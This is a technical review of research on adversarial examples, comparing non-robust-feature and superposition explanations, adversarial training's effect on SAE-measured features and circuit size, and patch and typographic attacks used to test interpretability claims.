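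Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on ten features taken from a robust linear model. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images after training on the random-label set, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-label set. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger part of the random-label result than his comparison suggests. Nonlinear robust features might reveal more leakage. This objection does not undermine the fixed-label result, and Goh thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of that result.

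Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit quirks of a single network. He trained ten other networks $f_i$ on the same task as the target network $f$ and searched for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimizes

$$L\big(f, x', t\big) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big] .$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class $t$, while the second keeps the other networks on the right class $y$. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-images experiment on CIFAR-10, moving every label to the next class. The table compares his method with a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted range after each one. Both methods could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

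| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fooled a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of the retrained network, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of the retrained network, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the correct labels from his perturbations. It learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels. So adversarial examples can exploit either useful patterns or quirks specific to one network, depending on how the attacker finds the examples.

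Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. He generated all-black (−1) and all-white (+1) images with a little pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, changes of 0.01 flipped nearly all its answers. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

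He also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is too loose, because combining any robust feature with something irrelevant can produce one. In the earlier two-pixel classifier with weights (1, 3), the score $x_1 + 3x_2$ predicts the class as well as $x_1$ does, since $x_2$ is 0 in every natural image. An attacker can reverse the score more easily by changing $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no predictive value. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases, but argue that these cannot explain their fixed-label result. An attack on this classifier mainly changes $x_2$, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn either $x_2$, which is useless on natural images, or $x_1$ with its meaning reversed. Neither would let the network classify ordinary photographs accurately.

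Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples exploit useful features. They argued that some do, so correcting quirks such as overfitting won't eliminate them all. They added that Nakkiran's examples didn't transfer between models, and that models trained on them didn't learn the correct labels, which fits their view that transfer and useful features occur together.

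### What the features mean to people

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, we can't expect an explanation of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. If they are right, interpretability methods that favour natural-looking pictures would hide part of what the network uses, and fixing this would require training a different network.

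This conclusion treats "non-robust" and "incomprehensible" as nearly the same thing, but whether a feature is robust depends on how much an attacker may change the input, not on whether people can understand the feature. The second pixel in the example above is non-robust, yet anyone can understand the rule "positive means class +1". People may also perceive more in adversarial images than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label that a computer would give to an adversarial image and did well above chance on most of the images.

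Goh's result suggests that some perturbations contain weak versions of cues that people already recognize. However, an accurate explanation of why one of Nakkiran's bugs works would describe an accident of a particular network and reveal little about how that network classifies ordinary images. The fixed-label experiment shows that invisible patterns can be enough to learn from, but not how much an ordinary network relies on them when visible shapes also indicate the correct label.

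### Interference as an opening for attack

In superposition, an attacker can raise a feature's reading without changing the feature itself. Suppose a target feature has an inner product of 0.1 with each of 400 others. Raising each of those by 0.02 adds 400 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.8, to the target's reading. This perturbation has a length of 0.4, and one of the same length applied directly to the target would add only 0.4. The negative bias that normally removes interference can fail when so many changes are coordinated.

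Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy networks. They calculated the attacks from the weights instead of following gradients, which avoids the gradient masking that a ReLU can cause. Shi and colleagues report that the perturbations were limited to a tenth of the average input's length, and that the networks' vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed.

Casper objected to reading this as evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples. The experiment shows only a correlation, and networks with more features to represent may be easier to attack simply because an attacker has more features to exploit. He also criticized the measure of superposition, "features per dimension", which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons. For the pentagon it is 5/2, or 2.5. Doubling every weight would raise it to 10 but wouldn't change which class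 a ReLU classifier without biases predicts for any input.

A commenter replied that the second criticism does not apply to Elhage and colleagues' network. The network uses the same weights to compress and reconstruct the features, so rescaling the weights would spoil the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues had also used a measure for individual features that doesn't depend on scale, and its results broadly matched those of the first measure. Casper accepted the clarification.

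Casper's most important objection relied on a study by Huang and colleagues (2022), which found deep, narrow networks more robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size. If narrow layers have more superposition, the superposition account predicts that deep, narrow networks should be less robust. Another reply questioned that premise, arguing that two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition, however the neurons are divided among layers. Casper answered that a narrow layer must still hold more information per neuron if it represents as much about each input as a wide layer does. The disagreement remains open because neither side had measured superposition in those networks.

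### The best attack on a compressed layer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the most effective attack on a simple classifier whose bottleneck layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes. An encoder $W_e$ turns the input $x$ into activations $h = W_e x$. Each class $c$ has a direction $w_c$ and a score $z_c = w_c^\top h$, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

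To move the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, an attacker has to raise $z_k - z_j$, which equals $(w_k - w_j)^\top h$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $h$ by $W_e\delta$, so it changes this difference by

$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta = g^\top\delta, \qquad g = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j) .$$

As in the linear classifier that Etmann and colleagues studied, the best perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ points along $g$:

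$$\delta^\star = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)\rVert},$$

and it changes the difference by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. In words, the attacker takes the target direction minus the source direction and uses the transposed encoder to translate it back into a change to the input.

The pentagon gives a small example if each feature is the evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the largest input value. The encoder's columns and the class directions are then the same five arrows. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, each entry of $g$ is that feature's overlap with arrow 2 minus its overlap with arrow 1:

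$$g = (-0.69,\; 0.69,\; 1.12,\; 0,\; -1.12) .$$

Features 3 and 5 account for about 72% of the perturbation's squared length, even though neither class depends on them. Increasing feature 3 helps the attack because its arrow is next to arrow 2 and far from arrow 1. Decreasing feature 5 helps because its arrow is next to arrow 1 and far from arrow 2. Feature 4 overlaps equally with both arrows, so changing it would not help the attack.

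For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), class 1 scores 1 and class 2 scores 0.31, so the attack has to close a gap of 0.69. Since $g$ has length 1.86, a perturbation of length 0.69/1.86, or about 0.37, reaches the boundary and changes the input to (0.86, 0.14, 0.22, 0, −0.22). Both classes then score 0.65, and the slightest further push produces an error although feature 1 is still by far the largest. If the five directions were at right angles, reaching the boundary would take a perturbation of length 0.71 and end at (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), where the right answer is also about to change.

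This attack gives feature 5 a negative value, but Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the attack must stay within that range, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.47 and produces an input of about (0.78, 0.22, 0.35, 0, 0), in which feature 1 is still the largest.

Doubling the unrestricted attack to a length of 0.74 gives the input (0.72, 0.28, 0.45, 0, −0.45). The two neurons then have exactly the same activations as for (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The compression has discarded the difference between the two inputs, so no later layer could distinguish them, however well it was trained.

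### Tests in synthetic classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a version of this task in which several input values could provide evidence for each class. They counted an attack as successful only if the network changed its answer while the class with the most evidence stayed the same. They could calculate whether the right answer had changed, whereas with photographs people have to judge this.

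PGD found perturbations close to the predicted ones. The average cosine between them ranged from 0.97 for 6 classes in two dimensions to 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. This agreement is limited evidence for superposition, because in a linear network $g$ is the gradient of $z_k - z_j$ with respect to the input, and PGD follows gradients. PGD would therefore match the prediction even if the class directions were at right angles. Two attacks that do not use the network's gradients also found perturbations aligned with the predicted direction, though less closely, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest setting.

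The experiments that vary the amount of crowding are more informative. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With two dimensions and perturbations of length 0.2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With ten classes in five dimensions, it was 87.2%. This helps to answer Casper's first objection, since the network with ten classes had more features to exploit but was far more robust than the one with eight. But the wider network also has more capacity, and a layer of fixed width can't have more orthogonal directions than dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as testing the mechanism by changing the width relative to the number of classes.

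The superposition account also explains when attacks should transfer between networks. Rotating all the arrows together preserves their inner products, so the best attack stays the same, but rearranging them can change it completely. Suppose a second network places the pentagon's arrows in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 around the circle. The first network's best perturbation from class 1 to class 2 then cancels out in the second network, leaving both of its neurons unchanged.

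To vary how similarly different networks arranged their features, Stevinson and colleagues changed which inputs tended to occur together:

- With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- With inputs correlated in pairs, the arrangements were somewhat more alike, and 33% transferred.
- With a cyclic pattern of correlation across all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

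### Tests in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next inserted a bottleneck just before the output layer of vision transformers and trained them on four sets of photographs. For each successful attack, they used the gradient of each class's score with respect to the pixels to calculate how the perturbation pushed that score. They compared the results with how much each class overlapped with the target direction minus the source direction. They excluded the source and target classes, which the attack necessarily affects. For example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse, as the overlaps predicted.

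The table shows results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Interference here is the average absolute cosine between class directions, and each attack could change every pixel by up to 2/255.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Interference | Correlation of the two profiles | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
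| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As the bottleneck widened, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34. Lower accuracy in the narrow networks does not seem to explain the trend, because versions of ResNet-50 that stayed above 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed it too. The trend also appeared without a built-in bottleneck. When stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions a network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

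These correlations show which other classes an attack affects, but not how easy the network is to fool. Interference at the output fell by about four-fifths across the table, yet accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, 20% were still classified correctly under attack with two dimensions, but only 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with clean accuracy, so adversarial vulnerability is not just a general lack of capacity. But the nearly constant accuracy under attack suggests that interference between class directions is not the main reason these vision transformers are vulnerable. The cause may lie in earlier layers, or in something other than superposition.

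The study could measure interference directly because the output layer's weights give the direction for each class. Feature directions in earlier layers are not given this way, so researchers would first have to estimate them, for instance with an SAE. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images supports that caution. The task had only one feature to represent, and he traced the vulnerability to fitting wrong labels.

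### Whether the accounts compete

Both explanations can be true of the same network, because Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns in inputs, while the superposition account describes how a network represents them. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that whether a feature is robust depends partly on how the network encodes it. In their view, the same feature could be robust if its direction were at right angles to those that affect the decision, and fragile if it overlapped with them.

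Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their view, perturbations look like noise because they change many features that share only an overlap with the target. They also propose that attacks combine parts of the network that are useful on ordinary images, which would explain why a new network can learn from the attacked images in the mislabelled-images experiment.

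The pentagon shows how this could work, at least when the first layer is fixed and only the output layer learns. We take one input of each class, apply the doubled attack towards the next class, and label the result as that class. In a network with the same arrangement of arrows, the altered input labelled 2 produces exactly the same activations as a clean class-2 input. An output layer trained on these examples will therefore classify clean inputs correctly, even though every label would look wrong to a person reading the five input values. In a network with the arrows in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, the same altered input still produces the activations of class 1, so the output layer learns to mislabel every clean input.

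In this example, a model trained on attacks that transfer therefore learns the correct labels, while one trained on attacks that don't transfer learns the shifted labels, much as Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran found with photographs. The example does not prove that superposition produced their results, because their networks also learned their early layers from the mislabelled images, and those layers might not arrange their features in the same way.

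The broad definition of a feature makes the accounts harder to separate. In the pentagon, the reading for feature 2 is

$$x_2 + 0.309\,(x_1 + x_3) - 0.809\,(x_4 + x_5) .$$

This is a function of the input that predicts class 2, and a perturbation can shift it up to 1.58 times as far as it can shift $x_2$ alone. Depending on the limit on perturbation size, it could therefore be a non-robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, even though its fragility comes entirely from compression.

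Separating the two causes would require changing one while keeping the other fixed. Removing non-robust features from the training images made ordinary networks more robust, but Stevinson and colleagues' correlation experiments show that changing the data can also change how a network arranges its features. Widening the bottleneck left the photographs unchanged but reduced interference only at the output layer. Gorton and Lewis note that researchers have no method for controlling superposition throughout a real network, so there they could test only the reverse, whether adversarial training reduces superposition.

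## Feature counts and circuit size in adversarially trained networks

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, adversarial training should reduce it, because less superposition leaves less interference for an attacker to exploit. Adversarial training does reduce superposition in toy models, where researchers know the features. In image classifiers and language models, researchers have to estimate the amount of superposition, and some estimates have risen after adversarial training while others have fallen.

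### Adversarial training in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis used Elhage and colleagues' toy network, with 100 features and 20 neurons. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature appeared, from in every input to in one input in ten, since rarer features lead to more superposition. They then trained new networks over the same range of frequencies, weighting the errors on clean and attacked inputs equally. Each attack was a single gradient step, a tenth as long as the average input.

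At a given feature frequency, adversarial training lowered both the network's vulnerability and its number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis compared one robust and one non-robust network in detail, and the robust one had half as much interference on average. The robust networks kept very similar patterns of overlap, and they were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. Vulnerability dipped sharply where the features formed opposite pairs, which supports this idea.

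The features-per-dimension measure uses squared weights, so it depends on both the number of feature vectors and their lengths. Shortening every vector to 71% of its length would halve both this measure and the interference without changing the angles between them. The results therefore don't show whether a robust network represents fewer features or the same features more weakly.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) counted a feature as dropped if its arrow was shorter than 0.01. In the same toy network, adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training at all four feature frequencies tested between 10% and 22%. Elimadi chose this range because the difference appeared consistently there. Both kinds of training dropped most features when features were much more common and kept them all when they were very rare.

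Elimadi's explanation is that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer to fit into the layer. To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6, labelling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, labelling them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every frequency, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two lowest frequencies.

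Much of this result follows from how the data is constructed. The attack's size is a tenth of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the large features. With Elimadi's settings, this is about 0.9 to 1.4. A small feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack can erase any one of them and, on a typical input, all of those present at once. Ignoring small features also adds little to the training error. Because the error is squared, missing a small feature adds at most 0.04, while missing a large one can add up to 36.

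The ordinary networks that kept all 100 features show that small feature size alone did not cause the adversarially trained networks to drop features. But the same 70 features were both the easiest to erase and the least important to the training error, so the experiment can't show which property mattered. Weighting the errors so that large and small features counted equally would help separate the two.

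In Elimadi's first experiment, all 100 features had the same distribution, so none was less robust than the others before training, yet adversarial training still dropped more of them. The features in Gorton and Lewis's networks also shared one distribution. Losing a separate class of non-robust features therefore cannot explain why superposition fell in either case. A simpler possibility is that every feature a network represents adds interference that an attack can exploit, so adversarial training favours representing fewer features.

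### SAE error in image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis measured how well SAEs could reconstruct the activations of real image classifiers. They took networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against perturbations of length 0, 1, 3 or 5, and trained SAEs on each of the four main stages. Each SAE could use only 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. For any given number of directions, the more robust networks' activations were easier to reconstruct.

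Gorton and Lewis take the lower SAE error as evidence of less superposition. A layer with more superposition has more features for an SAE to learn, more of them active at once, and more overlap between them, all of which can raise the error. They could not think of another change in the network that would lower it. But SAE error is a proxy for superposition, and it would also fall if fewer features were active on each image, even if the feature directions had always been orthogonal.

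Gorton and Lewis call the networks ResNet-18s but give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Either the name or the widths must be wrong, unless the networks were non-standard. The comparison between robust and ordinary networks can still hold as long as they all had the same design, but the widths matter for interpreting the number of active features.

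Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE features were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage, the average rose 2.8-fold, from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, the iterative attack. If that stage has 2,048 dimensions, 351 active features is about a sixth of its width. If it has 512, 351 is more than two-thirds of the width, and the SAE's description is not very sparse.

The increase fits the idea that attacks work by slightly changing many features at once. However, an SAE trained on ordinary images might also use more directions to describe any unfamiliar activation. A single-step gradient attack raised the count in the last stage only from 126 to 128. The experiment compares attacked images with clean ones, so it does not show whether adversarial training reduces superposition.

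### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure based on how evenly a layer spreads its activity over SAE features. They add up each feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives its share $p_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

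$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Suppose an SAE finds four features with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is $1.75\ln 2$, or about 1.21, so the layer has $F = e^{1.21}$, or about 3.36, effective features. Four equal shares would give 4, and the count approaches 1 as one feature's share approaches 1. Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of neurons $N$ and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition.

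| Shares of the four features | Effective features | Per neuron, in a layer of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The last row shows a limitation of this measure. Four different directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the features must overlap. The result is still below 1 because the formula uses only the features' activity, not the angles between them.

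In 100 toy networks, the effective count computed from SAE activations correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the known weights. Gorton and Lewis used the sum of squared weights for toy networks, but it gave badly distorted results when Bereska and colleagues applied it to SAE weights. The effective count depends on the size and settings of the SAE, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

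They then compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes and the width of the networks. Adversarial training changed the effective count in both directions:

- With two classes, the count rose to as much as double its original value.
- With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, particularly in early layers. The falls were larger on Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST.
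- With three classes, it often rose under weak adversarial training and fell under strong.
- In networks with one hidden layer, it fell at every level of difficulty when the layer had 8 neurons, but rose even with ten classes when it had 512.
- In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the last two stages. At a quarter of the usual width, the rise disappeared.

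Bereska and colleagues attribute this to how much capacity the task leaves unused. They argue that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop features. The results broadly fit this explanation, with exceptions such as some fully connected networks that had lower feature counts with two classes than with three. The explanation also doesn't specify how much capacity counts as spare, so it can't be used to predict whether a new network will gain or lose features.

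Part of the evidence comes from fitting a straight line to the feature counts at four strengths of adversarial training, but a straight line cannot describe a count that rises and then falls. For networks with several layers, Bereska and colleagues averaged the results across layers, giving more weight to layers with more parameters. In a ResNet-18, most of the parameters are in the last stages, so the average can rise even if the counts in the early stages fall.

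### Why the measurements conflict

Gorton and Lewis's result may be consistent with this explanation. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-18 trained on it may have little spare capacity. In that case, Bereska and colleagues would also expect fewer features.

The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same network. For example, a layer might represent four features at right angles before adversarial training, with two present in each image at independently varying strengths, and ten features at right angles afterwards, with only one present in each image. If all the features contribute equally over the whole dataset, the effective count rises from 4 to 10. But an SAE that has the correct directions and can use only one at a time would miss one of the two features in each image before adversarial training, and would reconstruct every image's activations exactly afterwards.

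The SAE error therefore suggests less superposition and the effective count suggests more, even though no features overlap before or after. SAE error at fixed sparsity depends heavily on how many features each image needs, while the effective count depends on how many features the network uses across all images. Neither group applied the other's measure to its own image classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the conflict comes from the measures and how much from the networks.

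Shi and colleagues regard both measures as proxies. They conclude only that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, and they leave open how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

The results are also relevant to why robust networks produce more readable gradients and feature visualizations. As Bereska and colleagues point out, if readability came only from having fewer features, adversarial training should reduce the count everywhere. Where the count rises, the network may instead be replacing features that people can't recognize with ones they can. Entropy cannot test this explanation because it does not measure what the features mean.

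### Simple representations and small circuits

Even if adversarial training clearly reduced the number of features, the network's computation might not be easier to reverse-engineer. Suppose fifty components of a language model each contribute a fiftieth of the evidence for the next word. The layer after them might represent that word as a single feature, but a circuit would need 45 of the components to reproduce 90% of their combined effect.

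*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests whether simpler representations come with smaller circuits in GPT-2 small. The task is indirect object identification, in which the model must predict who receives something. After "When Anna and Mark went to the shop, Mark gave a bottle to", the next word should be "Anna". The performance measure is the difference between the model's raw output scores for "Anna" and "Mark". Swapping the two names gives the corrupted prompt, for which "Mark" is correct.

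Elimadi continued training copies of the published model on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy trained normally, while six others also trained on attacks of various strengths. The attack altered each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, so that small changes were possible. The altered numbers don't have to correspond to any real text.

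In the main comparison, the attack could change each token by up to 10% of the average length of these lists. It raised the ordinary model's prediction error by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36. Both models still chose the right name on more than 99% of prompts, so a difference between their circuits would not simply reflect a loss of ability.

Elimadi trained SAEs on the activations entering the eighth of the model's twelve blocks. With an average of 32 active features per token, the SAE error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. Across the test prompts, 1,196 features were active at the relevant words in the robust model and 1,612 in the ordinary one. It took 276 features to account for 90% of the features' estimated influence on the answer in the robust model and 343 in the ordinary one. These are similar shares of the active features (23% and 21%), so the robust model's count was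 lower because fewer features were active, not because their influence was more concentrated.

A measure that doesn't use an SAE gave a consistent result, showing that the robust model's activations varied along fewer directions. That alone could make them easier for an SAE to reconstruct, which gives some support to the concern that SAE error can fall without any change in interference.

To find circuits, Elimadi used attribution patching to rank the model's 32,491 connections by their estimated effect on the score. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits that kept only the top-ranked connections.

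| Connections kept | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The robust model needed more connections than the ordinary model to reach 70% faithfulness (1,000 versus 512), the same number to reach 85% (1,000), and fewer to reach 90% (1,000 versus 4,000) and 95% (2,000 versus 16,000). Those 16,000 connections were about half of the ordinary model's total.

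The ordinary model can need fewer connections than the robust one to reproduce a smaller share of the effect, but more to reproduce a larger share, if it relies on a few strong connections and many weak ones. Suppose one connection in the ordinary model supplies 70% of the effect and thirty others supply 1% each, while the robust model has ten connections that supply 10% each. Reaching 70% takes one connection in the ordinary model and seven in the robust one, but reaching 90% takes 21 in the ordinary model and nine in the robust one.

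The exact sizes of the fourfold and eightfold gaps are uncertain. At 2,000 connections, the ordinary model missed the 90% threshold by only one percentage point. The robust model passed 95% at 2,000 connections but fell back to 92% at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and the ordinary model 16,000, a twofold difference. Elimadi ran the circuit search only once per model, on 200 prompts, and did not measure how much the results would vary with other prompts.

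The advantage at high faithfulness did recur. All six robust models reached 95% faithfulness with 2,000 connections, as did another trained on a different collection of web text. But the six were all compared with the same ordinary model, which needed 16,000 connections, and the ordinary model trained on the other collection needed only 8,000. Both of Elimadi's papers are single-author preprints, so independent replication would be especially useful.

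The faithfulness scale may be wrong. A circuit that keeps only one connection should score close to 0, because almost everything in it comes from the corrupted prompt, but the reported scores are −0.97 for the ordinary model and −0.98 for the robust one. Elimadi suggests that the ranking included connections that harm the answer. The calculation may instead have used 0 to mean no preference between the two names. The corrupted prompt swaps the names, which reverses the right answer, so a fully corrupted run would score about −1 on that scale.

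If so, correcting the scale would raise the ordinary model's score at 512 connections from 0.73 to about 0.86, and the robust model's from 0.61 to about 0.80. Elimadi treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit, and so disregards the range where the ordinary model did better. On the corrected scale, the ordinary model would reach 85% with half as many connections as the robust one, though the robust model would still need fewer at the highest levels of faithfulness.

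Calling robust networks simpler inside can mean several things. The network may represent fewer features per dimension, need fewer features to describe each input, use fewer features across many inputs, or need fewer connections to reproduce a behaviour. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) error fell with adversarial training in both the ImageNet classifiers and GPT-2 small. The number of features in use fell in GPT-2 small but rose in some image classifiers. Which model had the smaller circuit depended on the faithfulness required. A rough account of how GPT-2 small picks the right name could involve fewer connections in the ordinary model, while a nearly complete account would involve fewer in the robust model.

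## Attacks that test explanations, and defences built on internal features

Counting features or connections measures how long an explanation has to be, but not whether it is correct. One way to check an explanation is to use it to fool the network. If a detector that helps a classifier recognize sharks also responds to baseballs, adding a baseball to a photograph should push the classifier towards answering "shark". This prediction can be tested directly, whereas people can disagree about what a neuron means even when they have a readable picture of it.

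### Pasting one photograph into another

The baseball example comes from Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, who studied the image classifier InceptionV1. They collected activations from a million photographs, grouped similar ones, and drew a feature visualization of each group's average. They then estimated how much a group's activations $h$ contribute to the score $z_c$ of class $c$ as

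$$h\cdot\nabla_h z_c ,$$

and looked for groups that supported one class much more than a similar one. One group that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled both a shark's teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale did change the answer to "great white shark". A larger one changed it to "baseball".

Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs. The patches produced the intended wrong answer on about two in five images, or one in two when the team could choose the best corner and size. The team also tried patches of random noise to check whether the photographic patches worked merely by covering the original object. They tested only one network and report that they found no usable patch for many pairs of classes.

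A successful attack is stronger evidence for an explanation if nobody could have guessed the attack without looking inside the network. Another patch put noodles in a frying pan to make the network classify it as a wok. Someone who knew the training photographs might have predicted that, since woks probably appear with noodles more often than frying pans do. The baseball is better evidence because it has no obvious connection to whales or sharks.

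Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, searched for such weaknesses with an image generator. They changed the generator's internal activations by $\delta$ so that it produced a patch, and chose $\delta$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(a),\,y_{\text{target}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}(a)\Big], \qquad a = A(x,\delta,t,l).$$

Here $A$ transforms the patch by $t$ and pastes it into photograph $x$ at location $l$, and $C$ is the classifier. Averaging over photographs, transformations and locations stops the patch from relying on the details of a single image. The term $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalizes fine-grained patterns. Optional parts of it reward patches that look realistic and resemble a specific class other than the target.

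The patches also worked in physical form. The team printed the best 10 of 100 and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 31%, a drop of less than half from its level on digital images, though confidence varied widely.

Patches designed to make a classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. But the circles might not have caused the mistake, because a patch can also work through a faint pattern that people overlook, as with the non-robust features discussed earlier. To rule this out, Casper and colleagues pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light beside a bee, and the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". This was a proof of concept. For most of their attacks they tried up to ten natural images, and the examples they show are the six most affected photographs out of fifty.

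Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search for copy/paste attacks, which had relied on human guesswork. Their method, SNAFUE, makes ten synthetic patches and searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the most similar activations near the end of the network. It discards images that the network already associates with the target class, tests the 300 closest, and keeps the ten that work best. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that Casper and colleagues knew of. It also found new attacks, such as adding a picture of a cat to an image of an envelope so that the network classifies it as a carton.

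Its wider results were more modest. The researchers attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes five times, aiming at the classes the network most readily confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% succeeded on at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the target class and screened in the same way. When the team tried to turn clothing into traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did. Either the collection lacked the right objects, or much of the synthetic patches' effect came from something other than what people see in them.

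### Written words that mislead CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP learns to match images with captions, and some of its neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to written text associated with it. OpenAI describes one neuron that responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. This suggested that writing dollar signs across a photograph of a dog would make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank, and it did.

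Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how often such typographic attacks work. They printed a short text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering about 7 to 8% of the pixels. They found some texts by examining neurons and others by trying short class names. Without the text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

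| Text added | Wrong answer sought | How the team found it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Examining neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Trying class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Examining neurons | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | Examining neurons | 36.4% |

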